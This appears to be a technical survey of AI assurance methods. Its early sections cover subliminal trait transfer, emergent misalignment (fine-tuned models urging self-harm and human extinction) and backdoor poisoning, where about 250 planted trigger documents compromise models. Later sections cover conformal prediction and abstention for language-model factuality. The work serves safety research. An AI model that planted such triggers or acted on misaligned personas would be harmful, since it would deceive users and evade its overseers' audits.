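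The team also trained a simple classifier to tell the trait-carrying number lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the trait-carrying one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and an auditor reading the lists would do no better.

The effect also depends on details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a low-rank add-on, not when they updated all the weights. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The researchers consider the effect too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

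Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning when they updated all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found that teacher and student need not share a starting model, although transfer through numbers was usually much weaker when they didn't. They counted a student as a clear case if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

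| Teacher and student | Students that were clear cases | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A few unrelated pairs showed large rises of up to 61 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

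### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the data show no sign of the problem. In emergent misalignment, an auditor could see that something is wrong with the data but would probably expect a much narrower effect. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. Besides writing unsafe code, as a reader of the data might predict, the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

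The headline rate of 20% harmful answers came from eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Control models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so programming exercises alone were not responsible. Control models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes didn't show it either, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples does give harmful answers if the questions resemble its training prompts.

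Training data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The team traced the change to activation patterns that also occur when a model processes text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening one such pattern made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the altered models behave better. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthens a "toxic persona" the model had already learned.

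Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject that explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Of the methods covered here, this comes closest to predicting behaviour from training data, but it requires access to the original model and only ranks groups of questions by risk. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content cut the rate of harmful answers by about half. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the dispute remains open because researchers have tested the rival explanations on very different models and data.

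Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It also appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment at that point, but became misaligned as training continued. The same data can therefore produce a well-behaved model or a harmful one, depending on when training stops, so an auditor who knows what is in the data set also needs to know how long the model was trained on it.

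### A few hundred documents among millions

The data sets used to train language models from scratch are too large to read in full, so an auditor would have to read a sample. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling does little against deliberate tampering. The researchers planted documents that taught models to malfunction when a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

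If all documents are about as long as the planted ones, the smallest model's data set contains about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has a 30% chance of drawing at least one planted document from the first set, but only a 1.6% chance from the second. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 86,000 documents from the first set or 1.9 million from the second. The auditor therefore has to read more documents as the data set grows, even though the attacker needs to plant only about the same number.

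Software can scan every document, but someone must first specify what it should look for. A test of the finished model will also miss the malfunction if it never uses the trigger. Theorists have shown that, under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain deliberately planted flaws.

### What an auditor can still do with a training record

These findings rule out approving a model because its training data look harmless. Process assurance still has other uses, including finding out what caused a behaviour. Researchers could trace the changed behaviour to the owl prompt or the insecure code only because they knew exactly how two training runs differed. After a failure, an investigator with a complete training record can test whether suspect data caused it by repeating the run without them. This is affordable for fine-tuning, but rarely for a frontier model's whole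 training.

Tracing the cause without retraining is less reliable. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of the misaligned patterns. They found many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably reproduce the misalignment.

A record can also show that a named document was not in the training data, provided the developer can rule out undeclared data. But the document may still have influenced the model through a teacher model. One student in *Beyond Owls* partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function that its teacher had learned from 50,000 examples, none of which were in the student's data. To rule this out, the auditor would also need the teacher's training records.

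Supporters of process assurance can fairly object that only someone who looked at the numbers alone would have missed the owl preference. On this view, subliminal learning is a reason to collect more process evidence. A lineage record, which lists the models that a new model or its data came from, would have shown that teacher and student shared a starting model. A record of how the numbers were made would have included the instruction to love owls. Live Science quotes Cloud and colleagues making a similar argument, that safety evaluations should examine where models and data come from.

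I think this is right, but a lineage record can only indicate a risk. Ministral student models shared a starting model with their teachers and picked up almost nothing from them, while some of Tang and colleagues' students picked up a preference from unrelated models. The developer may also not know that the teacher has a harmful trait. Someone still has to test the student, so outside testing (covered in a later section) matters even when the training record is complete.

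The training record can make those tests much better. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

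## Removing doubtful claims to reach a stated error rate (conformal prediction)

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works from a model's answers rather than its training record. Even a complete record doesn't show how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. People check a sample of the answers and use the results to set a rule for handling new ones. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing the method in the 1990s, and researchers now use it to delete doubtful claims from text that language models write. The method provides a guarantee for each output, but it holds only on average over many answers.

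### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a delivery firm's software predicts how long each journey will take, and the firm wants to quote a range that contains the true time in 90% of cases. The firm sets aside n past journeys that the software has never seen, called the calibration set. It gives each journey a score, in this case the size of the prediction error in minutes. It then sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where

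k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the error rate the firm will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 minutes, the firm quotes its prediction plus or minus 12 minutes.

A short argument shows why this works, assuming no two scores are equal:

1. Add the new journey's score to the 19 old ones, which makes 20 scores.
2. Assume the journeys are exchangeable, meaning that one could reorder them without changing their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20.
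3. The new error is within 12 minutes exactly when its rank is 18 or lower.
4. The chance of this is 18/20, or 90%.

Coverage is the probability that the predicted set contains the correct answer. In general it equals k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument assumes nothing about the software, so even a poor model gets valid ranges, though they are wide. It does require exchangeability, which holds if the old and new journeys are random draws from the same source. Exchangeability fails if the firm calibrates in summer and then delivers in snow, a change statisticians call distribution shift.

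Strict targets require many calibration cases. With n = 19 and α = 0.04, k is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the only valid range contains every possible time. The firm needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which means 99 for an error rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With a language model, someone has to check the answer in each case.

### From a set of answers to one correct answer

For a multiple-choice question, the predicted set is a short list of options. In open-ended generation, nobody can list all the possible answers, and a user wants only one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, solved this problem using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

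For any answer y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail it. Suppose the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the full truth y* is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". If the model answers "Kentucky", E(y) contains this farm and every other place in Kentucky. Therefore

y* is in E(y) ⇔ y* entails y ⇔ y is correct

If a method makes the set contain the truth 90% of the time, the answer is also correct 90% of the time, and nobody has to write the set down. A vaguer answer, such as "the United States", has a larger set. Deleting a claim from a longer answer also enlarges the set, just as the delivery firm widens its range to be right more often.

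Mohri and Hashimoto call their method conformal factuality. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In the main experiments, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question and then checked how many of them supported the claim.
3. People check every claim in the calibration answers. The score of a calibration question is the confidence score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is true.
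4. The k-th smallest of these question scores becomes the threshold. For a new question, the software deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

The new answer still contains a false claim only if its highest-scoring false claim scores above the threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, this happens with probability at most α.

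#### A biography of Michael Valpy

One published example is GPT-4's short biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, filtered with a target of 80%. The table shows the main claims and what happened to them. The scores and the threshold of 2 are made up to show how the method works.

| Claim | Supporting answers out of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He is a Canadian journalist, author and lecturer | 5 | Kept |
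| He is best known as a senior writer for The Globe and Mail | 5 | Kept |
| He has written several books on Canadian politics and history | 4 | Kept |
| He has taught journalism at several universities | 3 | Kept |
| He was born on 30 July 1942 in Toronto | 1 | Deleted |
| He was nominated three times for the Governor General's Award | 0 | Deleted |

The deleted claims included the biography's falsehoods. The remaining text was less informative but still useful. For an athlete called Luis Guillermo Rivera, the filter deleted everything, and the user got only an admission of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

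In a mathematics example, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly computed i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i and gave the total as 3i. The filter removed the faulty step and the total, leaving the user to finish i + i⁻²⁵ + i.

### The first results, with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on the first 50 questions from each of three collections. The percentages are the shares of answers with no false claim.

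| Questions | GPT-4 alone | After deleting claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore: short biographies | 30% | 80% |
| NaturalQuestions: real Google searches | 78% | 93% |
| MATH: competition problems | 75% | 95% |

This meant deleting about half the claims in the biographies. For the search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims produced a gain of about 15 percentage points. These figures are dated because today's models make fewer and different mistakes, but they showed that the method could work on free text from a model whose weights were secret.

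They also randomly split each set of 50 questions in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of correct answers closely matched the target on average, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test half had only about 25 questions.

### What the stated error rate averages over

The 90% in a conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over questions. A company usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. If it was unlucky with its calibration set, its answers over those months will have a higher error rate than it promised.

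The size of this effect is known exactly if the cases are independent draws from one source and no scores are tied. The true coverage of a threshold is then itself random and follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is the rank used. For a 90% target:

| Calibration cases | Distribution of the true coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% |
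| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.9 points | 88% to 91.5% |

With 19 cases, the true coverage has about a one in twelve chance of being below 80%. With 999, this practically never happens. A buyer should therefore ask how many cases the supplier used.

Even with more calibration cases, the guarantee is still marginal, meaning it holds on average over questions, so some subjects can have far more errors than others. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They had models write about eight topics and set one threshold for all of them, with a target of 80% of answers containing no false claim. The "one threshold" columns below show the actual share for five of the topics.

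| Topic | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 73% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Artworks | 75% | 81% | 65% | 81% |
| Events | 78% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| Movies | 84% | 79% | 88% | 80% |
| Inventions | 86% | 81% | 86% | 80% |

A user who asks Gemma only about artworks would see errors in 35% of answers instead of the promised 20%.

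### Guarantees for groups of questions

Users would prefer a conditional guarantee, one that holds for their own question. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without strong assumptions about the data. A new question has probably never appeared in the calibration set, so the calibration data are equally consistent with the model being right or wrong about it. A rule that must meet the guarantee in both cases has to delete nearly every claim.

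What can be guaranteed is correctness within groups chosen beforehand:

P(no false claim remains | the question is in group G) ≥ 1 − α, for every G on the list

The simplest way to achieve this is to set a separate threshold for each group, but then each group needs its own set of checked answers. A hospital with 50 specialties and 99 cases for each would have to check almost 5,000 answers. Groups can also overlap, since a question may concern both children and heart disease. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a formula that computes the threshold from features of the question and satisfies all the group conditions together. Someone still has to choose the groups in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover a badly served group that isn't on the list.

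They also let the promised level vary. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter had to delete almost all of the answer to guarantee it at 90%, but could keep almost all of it at 63%. The software can therefore choose a level that keeps at least 70% of the claims and report that level to the user. In tests on medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual share of correct answers well.

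This is more honest than one fixed figure, but it doesn't make the answer safer. A patient who reads that an answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors mainly learns that they should ask someone else. Better confidence scores help more, because with them the filter can meet the same guarantee while deleting fewer true claims. Cherian and colleagues raised the share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39% by learning how to combine four scoring methods.

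Rubashevskii and colleagues use part of the calibration data to train a small network that estimates, from a question's wording, how strict the threshold should be, so they need no list of groups. They divide all scores by this estimate and then apply the ordinary conformal method to the remaining calibration data. The marginal guarantee holds however bad the network is, because the network is fixed before the remaining data is used. As the "adaptive" columns in the table show, the topics end up much closer to 80%. The average deviation from the target across all eight topics fell from 3.6 points to 0.9 for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. These improvements are measured rather than proven, since the proof still covers only the average over all questions.

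With either threshold, the software deleted more than 80% of Mistral's claims, including about 82% of the correct ones, and left fewer than four claims per answer. The models tested were small, and the confidence scores poorly separated true claims from false ones. But the target was only 80%, which few people would accept for medical advice.

### Keeping a chain of reasoning intact

Deleting claims one at a time works tolerably well for biographies, where a birth date and a job title don't depend on each other. In a proof, though, later steps depend on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the standard proof that √2 is irrational, where the step "p² is even" makes sense only if the earlier step "p² = 2q²" is still there.

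Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, found that the original method can delete a step but keep a later one that depends on it. In one problem about points on a straight line, the filter deleted the second expression for the slope but kept the next step, which began by setting the two expressions equal. Their method therefore requires every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps kept before it.

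To achieve this, GPT-4o draws a graph showing which steps each step relies on. The filter considers only selections that include everything each selected step relies on, and conformal calibration chooses among them. On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered answers met the stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. The guarantee now also depends on GPT-4o drawing adequate graphs, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked in experiments but can't ensure.

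Their standard doesn't require an answer to be relevant or complete. A logically sound digression or the first half of a proof would count as correct. Deleting claims can also mislead. For example, an answer might say that adults may take two tablets but people with kidney disease should take none. If the filter deletes the warning, the remaining claim may be true in general but dangerous for a reader with kidney disease.

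A language model can fill the gaps that deletion leaves, but it may add new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tries to avoid this repair step by calibrating how the model generates text, so that it produces complete answers from a region of high confidence. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) proposes regenerating faulty steps instead of deleting them.

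### Empty answers and borrowed calibration data

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It examined retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system receives a reference text along with each question, using 13 open models with 135 million to 117 billion weights. The questions comprised 601 requests for biographies, 1,050 mathematics problems and 1,000 Google searches. The conditions were favourable because the reference text always contained the information the model needed to answer.

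At high targets, many answers were empty or nearly so. An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. If the filter returns nothing for 80% of questions and half of the remaining answers contain an error, the system still meets a 90% target. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are non-empty, how many of those are free of errors, and how many still contain enough to answer the question. The next section covers systems that decline openly and whose errors are measured only on the questions they answer.

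They then tested what happens when the calibration data come from a different model. They set one threshold using the 50 hand-labelled examples per task that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4, and another using 50 questions answered by the model under test. Qwen3-4B met its targets when calibrated on its own data but could miss them when calibrated on GPT-4's, especially at high target levels, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics. Both sets were equally small, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. With GPT-4's data, some scoring methods still met the targets for Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they did not do so for other models.

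In a further test, the team replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Putting the same proportion of falsehoods into the calibration data restored the guarantee but also produced many more empty answers. When the proportion in the calibration data was too low, the system fell short of its target.

None of this contradicts the theorem behind conformal prediction, which applies only when exchangeability holds. The remedy for borrowed data is to calibrate on the model in use, but an operator has to know when that model has changed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that even small changes can matter. It tested eight small models on the same kinds of question, varying only how coarsely the software rounds the weights and how much randomness it uses in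 choosing tokens. Checking the guarantee only under the settings used for calibration substantially overstated how reliable the models were under other settings.

A provider that rounds a model's weights more coarsely without telling its customers may invalidate their calibration. Process assurance can help, because the proofs of inference described earlier could reveal the rounding, but not a change in what users ask, which can also invalidate the calibration.

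### When none of the model's answers is right

Other researchers keep the answers whole and return several of them. The system samples answers to a question and keeps the ones with high enough confidence, with a guarantee that at least one of those it keeps is correct. Earlier work of this kind often assumed that the sample always contains a correct answer, but when it doesn't, no confidence threshold can produce a set that includes one.

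Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate this limit before offering any guarantee. They draw 20 answers to each calibration question and count the questions for which all 20 are wrong. If that happens for 150 out of 1,000, even a system that shows users all 20 answers will fail about 15% of the time, so coverage can't be guaranteed above about 85%. In tests with five models on six sets of questions, coverage typically fell short when the target was stricter than this limit and met the target otherwise. Drawing more answers raised the achievable coverage, but with diminishing returns.

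This limit can leave the answer sets far short of their target. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and aimed for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 37% of the time on SimpleQA and 53% on PopQA, two collections of factual questions. These were exactly the shares of questions for which at least one of the 50 answers matched the reference answer. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights, produced a match for 37% of SimpleQA questions and 57% of PopQA questions. A frontier model would answer more of these questions correctly, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

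Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the wording of a question whether the model would produce a match. Average coverage across models and tests was 65% for all questions and 74% for those the classifier accepted, which is still well short of 90%.

Another version adds a label meaning "the right answer may not be here", which counts as correct when no sampled answer matches. With this label, average coverage reached 92%. But the system attached the label to 46% of questions, and in about four out of ten of those cases the sample did contain a matching answer. Coverage therefore meets the target partly because it includes questions where the system found no matching answer but applied the label.

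### Who decides that a claim is true?

Every figure in this section depends on somebody's judgement of which claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd-workers. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as false. Their theorem holds for any judge, whether an expert or an automated fact-checker, but it guarantees only that this judge would find no false claim in the answer.

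Checking claims by hand is slow, so later studies mostly use a language model as the judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and compared it with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. With 200 claims, this gap could easily be chance, so the model agreed with each student about as often as they agreed with each other. This doesn't show that any of the three was right. The students had the same reference text and still disagreed about roughly a quarter of the claims, so a guarantee that 95% of answers are entirely true is more precise than the labels it is based on.

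Rubashevskii and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human judgments on 40 claims. It scored 0.898 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. In most disagreements, GPT-4o rejected a correct claim, which makes the filter stricter than necessary but not less safe.

The dangerous mistake is to accept a false claim. Let β be the probability that the judge would pass a filtered answer that contains a falsehood. An answer is wrong either when the judge would object, which happens with probability at most α, or when the judge would miss the error. Therefore

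P(the answer contains a false claim) ≤ α + β

Errors in individual claims add up. If an answer keeps five claims, and each has an independent 2% chance of being a falsehood that the judge would accept, then β is about 10%, and a nominal 90% guarantee is really only about 80%. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because the same judge would label the additional cases too.

Using one model to check another's claims is particularly risky when both were trained on similar text. If both learned the same out-of-date dosing table, for example, the first could output the old dose with high confidence and the second could label it true, so the calibration data would not include the error. Giving the second model a reference text reduces this risk, but "true" then means "supported by the reference", and the reference may also be out of date.

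Matching rules can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if another model rates it similar enough to the reference, with a default cut-off of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day" differ by one word, and a similarity score may well treat them as the same answer. A deployer can check for such errors by having qualified people review a random sample of the judge's verdicts on its own users' questions, including the claims the judge accepted. The sample gives an estimate of β, with a margin of error, and the deployer can add that estimate to α before promising an error rate.

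## Letting a model decline to answer

Deleting doubtful claims sometimes leaves the user with an empty answer. A system can instead measure its confidence in the whole answer and openly decline to respond if that confidence is too low. Researchers call this selective prediction or abstention. It can provide a per-output guarantee, though again only on average over cases.

### Answer rate and selective risk

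The answer rate is the share of questions a system answers rather than declines. The selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", but that term means something different in conformal prediction.

Suppose a medical model answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the software shows only answers that score at least 0.6, users might see 800 answers, 80 of them wrong. The answer rate is then 80%, and the selective risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong, is 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might leave 400 answers with 8 errors, for an answer rate of 40% and a selective risk of 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the selective risk only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. If the scores were random, a higher threshold would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion,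 and the selective risk would stay the same.

The observed 2% could also be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to turn a threshold into a guarantee. Take a random sample of cases with known answers, and suppose the system answers n of them and gets k wrong. The upper bound b on the selective risk is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

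The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, an error rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so b is a 95% upper bound on the true error rate.

If none of the answers is wrong, only the term for j = 0 remains. For 300 independent answers,

(1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system makes no errors in 300 answers, its selective risk (the error rate on the questions it answers) is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. One error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A system that answers only 20% of questions needs about 1,500 questions to produce 300 answers.

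This calculation assumes that developers fixed the threshold beforehand. If they try many thresholds and keep the best, they will tend to pick one that did well on that sample by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searches by repeatedly halving the range, so it tries only about log₂ m thresholds on m cases, and it divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 cases it tries ten, and the bound for 300 answers without an error rises from 1% to about 1.75%.

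They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 images to set the threshold and about as many to test it. The table shows the results for a network called ResNet-50. Each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Guaranteed maximum selective risk | Answer rate on test images | Selective risk on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
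| 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 87% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 96% | 24.5% |

The network had to decline about half the images to reduce its error rate from about 25% to 5%.

### Two meanings of "5% errors"

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 50 wrong. It gives a wrong answer to 5% of all questions, but 25% of its answers are wrong. The two figures are related as follows:

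P(the system answers and is wrong) = answer rate × selective risk

A supplier could truthfully advertise the 5%. But someone reading an answer already knows that the system didn't decline, so for that reader the chance of error is 25%. The 5% is useful to an operator who wants to limit the number of wrong answers a day.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied conformal methods to this problem. Their confidence score relies on the observation that a language model's answers tend to vary when it is guessing. The method, which they tested with Google's Gemini Pro, works as follows:

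1. The model writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and ten more with some randomness.
2. The model then judges how many of the ten match the first answer. This number is the score. A finer version averages the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each.
3. For each threshold λ, the software computes L(λ), the share of n calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. Questions it declines count as successes.
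4. It chooses the lowest threshold for which (n × L(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the new question as an error. With 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, the system may answer at most four of them wrongly. If the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, the probability that the system answers a new question and is wrong is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. The method therefore limits this probability but not the selective risk.

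The researchers used two collections of questions. Temporal Sequences contains puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given when other people saw them elsewhere. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions with short answers. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column is the average share of questions answered wrongly divided by the average answer rate.

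| Questions and target α | Confidence score | Answer rate | Answered wrongly, of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Number of matches | 60% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Weighted number of matches | 67% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability of the answer's tokens | 39% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Number of matches | 0% | 0% | None given |
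| TriviaQA, 10% | Weighted number of matches | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer's tokens | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |

On the puzzles, agreement between answers was a much better signal than token probabilities. On TriviaQA, the system with the weighted score declined to answer 65% of the questions and met its 10% target, but about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong. Its error rate was roughly the same when it answered nearly every question, so declining did not make its answers more reliable.

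When it used the plain number of matches, the system declined every TriviaQA question because even the highest threshold, which requires all ten extra answers to match, failed to meet the target. Gemini must therefore have given the same wrong answer every time for about a tenth of the questions.

The measured error rates also depend on an automated judge. For the puzzles, a common measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of 100 answers, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model as the judge instead. It wrongly accepted about four in 100. They calculate that the true share of questions answered wrongly could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured share, which is as large as the target error rate.

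### Controlling the error rate among the answers given

Two methods from 2026 aim at the selective risk. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that this is the more useful quantity because anyone can see whether the system has answered. The operator chooses an answer rate, and the method computes a lower bound on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of calibration questions correctly, and the operator sets the threshold so that it answers half of all questions. If the threshold keeps 75% of the correct answers, then

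P(correct | the system answers) ≥ 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 90%

apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set. But the proof treats the 60% measured on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, that measurement has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which would shift the bound by about 7. An operator who wants a firm guarantee would have to allow for this uncertainty, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound does.

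Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply the binomial bound to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They choose the highest answer rate for which the upper bound on the selective risk stays within the target. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, repeating each test with 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test questions. The table shows the results for three of the models on TriviaQA with a 5% target.

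| Model | Error rate without declining | Splits with no valid threshold | Answer rate in the other splits | Selective risk in the other splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 30% | 5.7% |

Qwen and Vicuna have similar error rates when they can't decline to answer, but with declining allowed, Qwen could meet the target in most splits and Vicuna almost never could. The method reports when it finds no valid threshold, which is better than giving the operator one that doesn't work. The exact binomial bound matters here because with a simpler, looser formula, six of the seven models had no valid threshold in any split.

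The proof requires developers to fix a list of possible thresholds in advance and divide δ among them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou instead tried every score in the calibration set, without dividing δ. They justify this with a procedure called fixed-sequence testing, but their published algorithm continues past the first threshold that fails, where that procedure would stop. Average error rates still fell below the target in nearly all tests. The exceptions were Vicuna 7B, with 5.7% in a single split, and the larger Vicuna 13B on multiple-choice questions, with 5.5% across the 14 splits that had a valid threshold. Thresholds that pass so rarely have probably passed by luck.

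### How well confidence signals work

A binomial bound is valid for any confidence score, but a poor score leads to a low answer rate or no valid threshold at all. One widely used score, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. If it answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times, the entropy H is about 0.67 nats. If it answers Sydney all ten times, H is 0, the same as if it had correctly answered Canberra every time.

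*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports many such confidently wrong answers in tests of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on general and medical questions. For Qwen3-4B, a large share of the TriviaQA answers, both correct and wrong, had an entropy near zero. Any threshold on entropy accepts all the answers with zero entropy. If 15% of those are wrong, no threshold can bring the selective risk below 15%.

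Phillips and colleagues found that Ministral 8B, using entropy-based scores, couldn't reach an error rate of 15% or less on biomedical questions unless it declined almost all of them. When they set thresholds for strict targets, the error rates on new questions were well above those targets. They had chosen the thresholds from the observed error rate, without a confidence bound. With a bound, they would have seen the problem, but the system would then have had to decline nearly all the questions.

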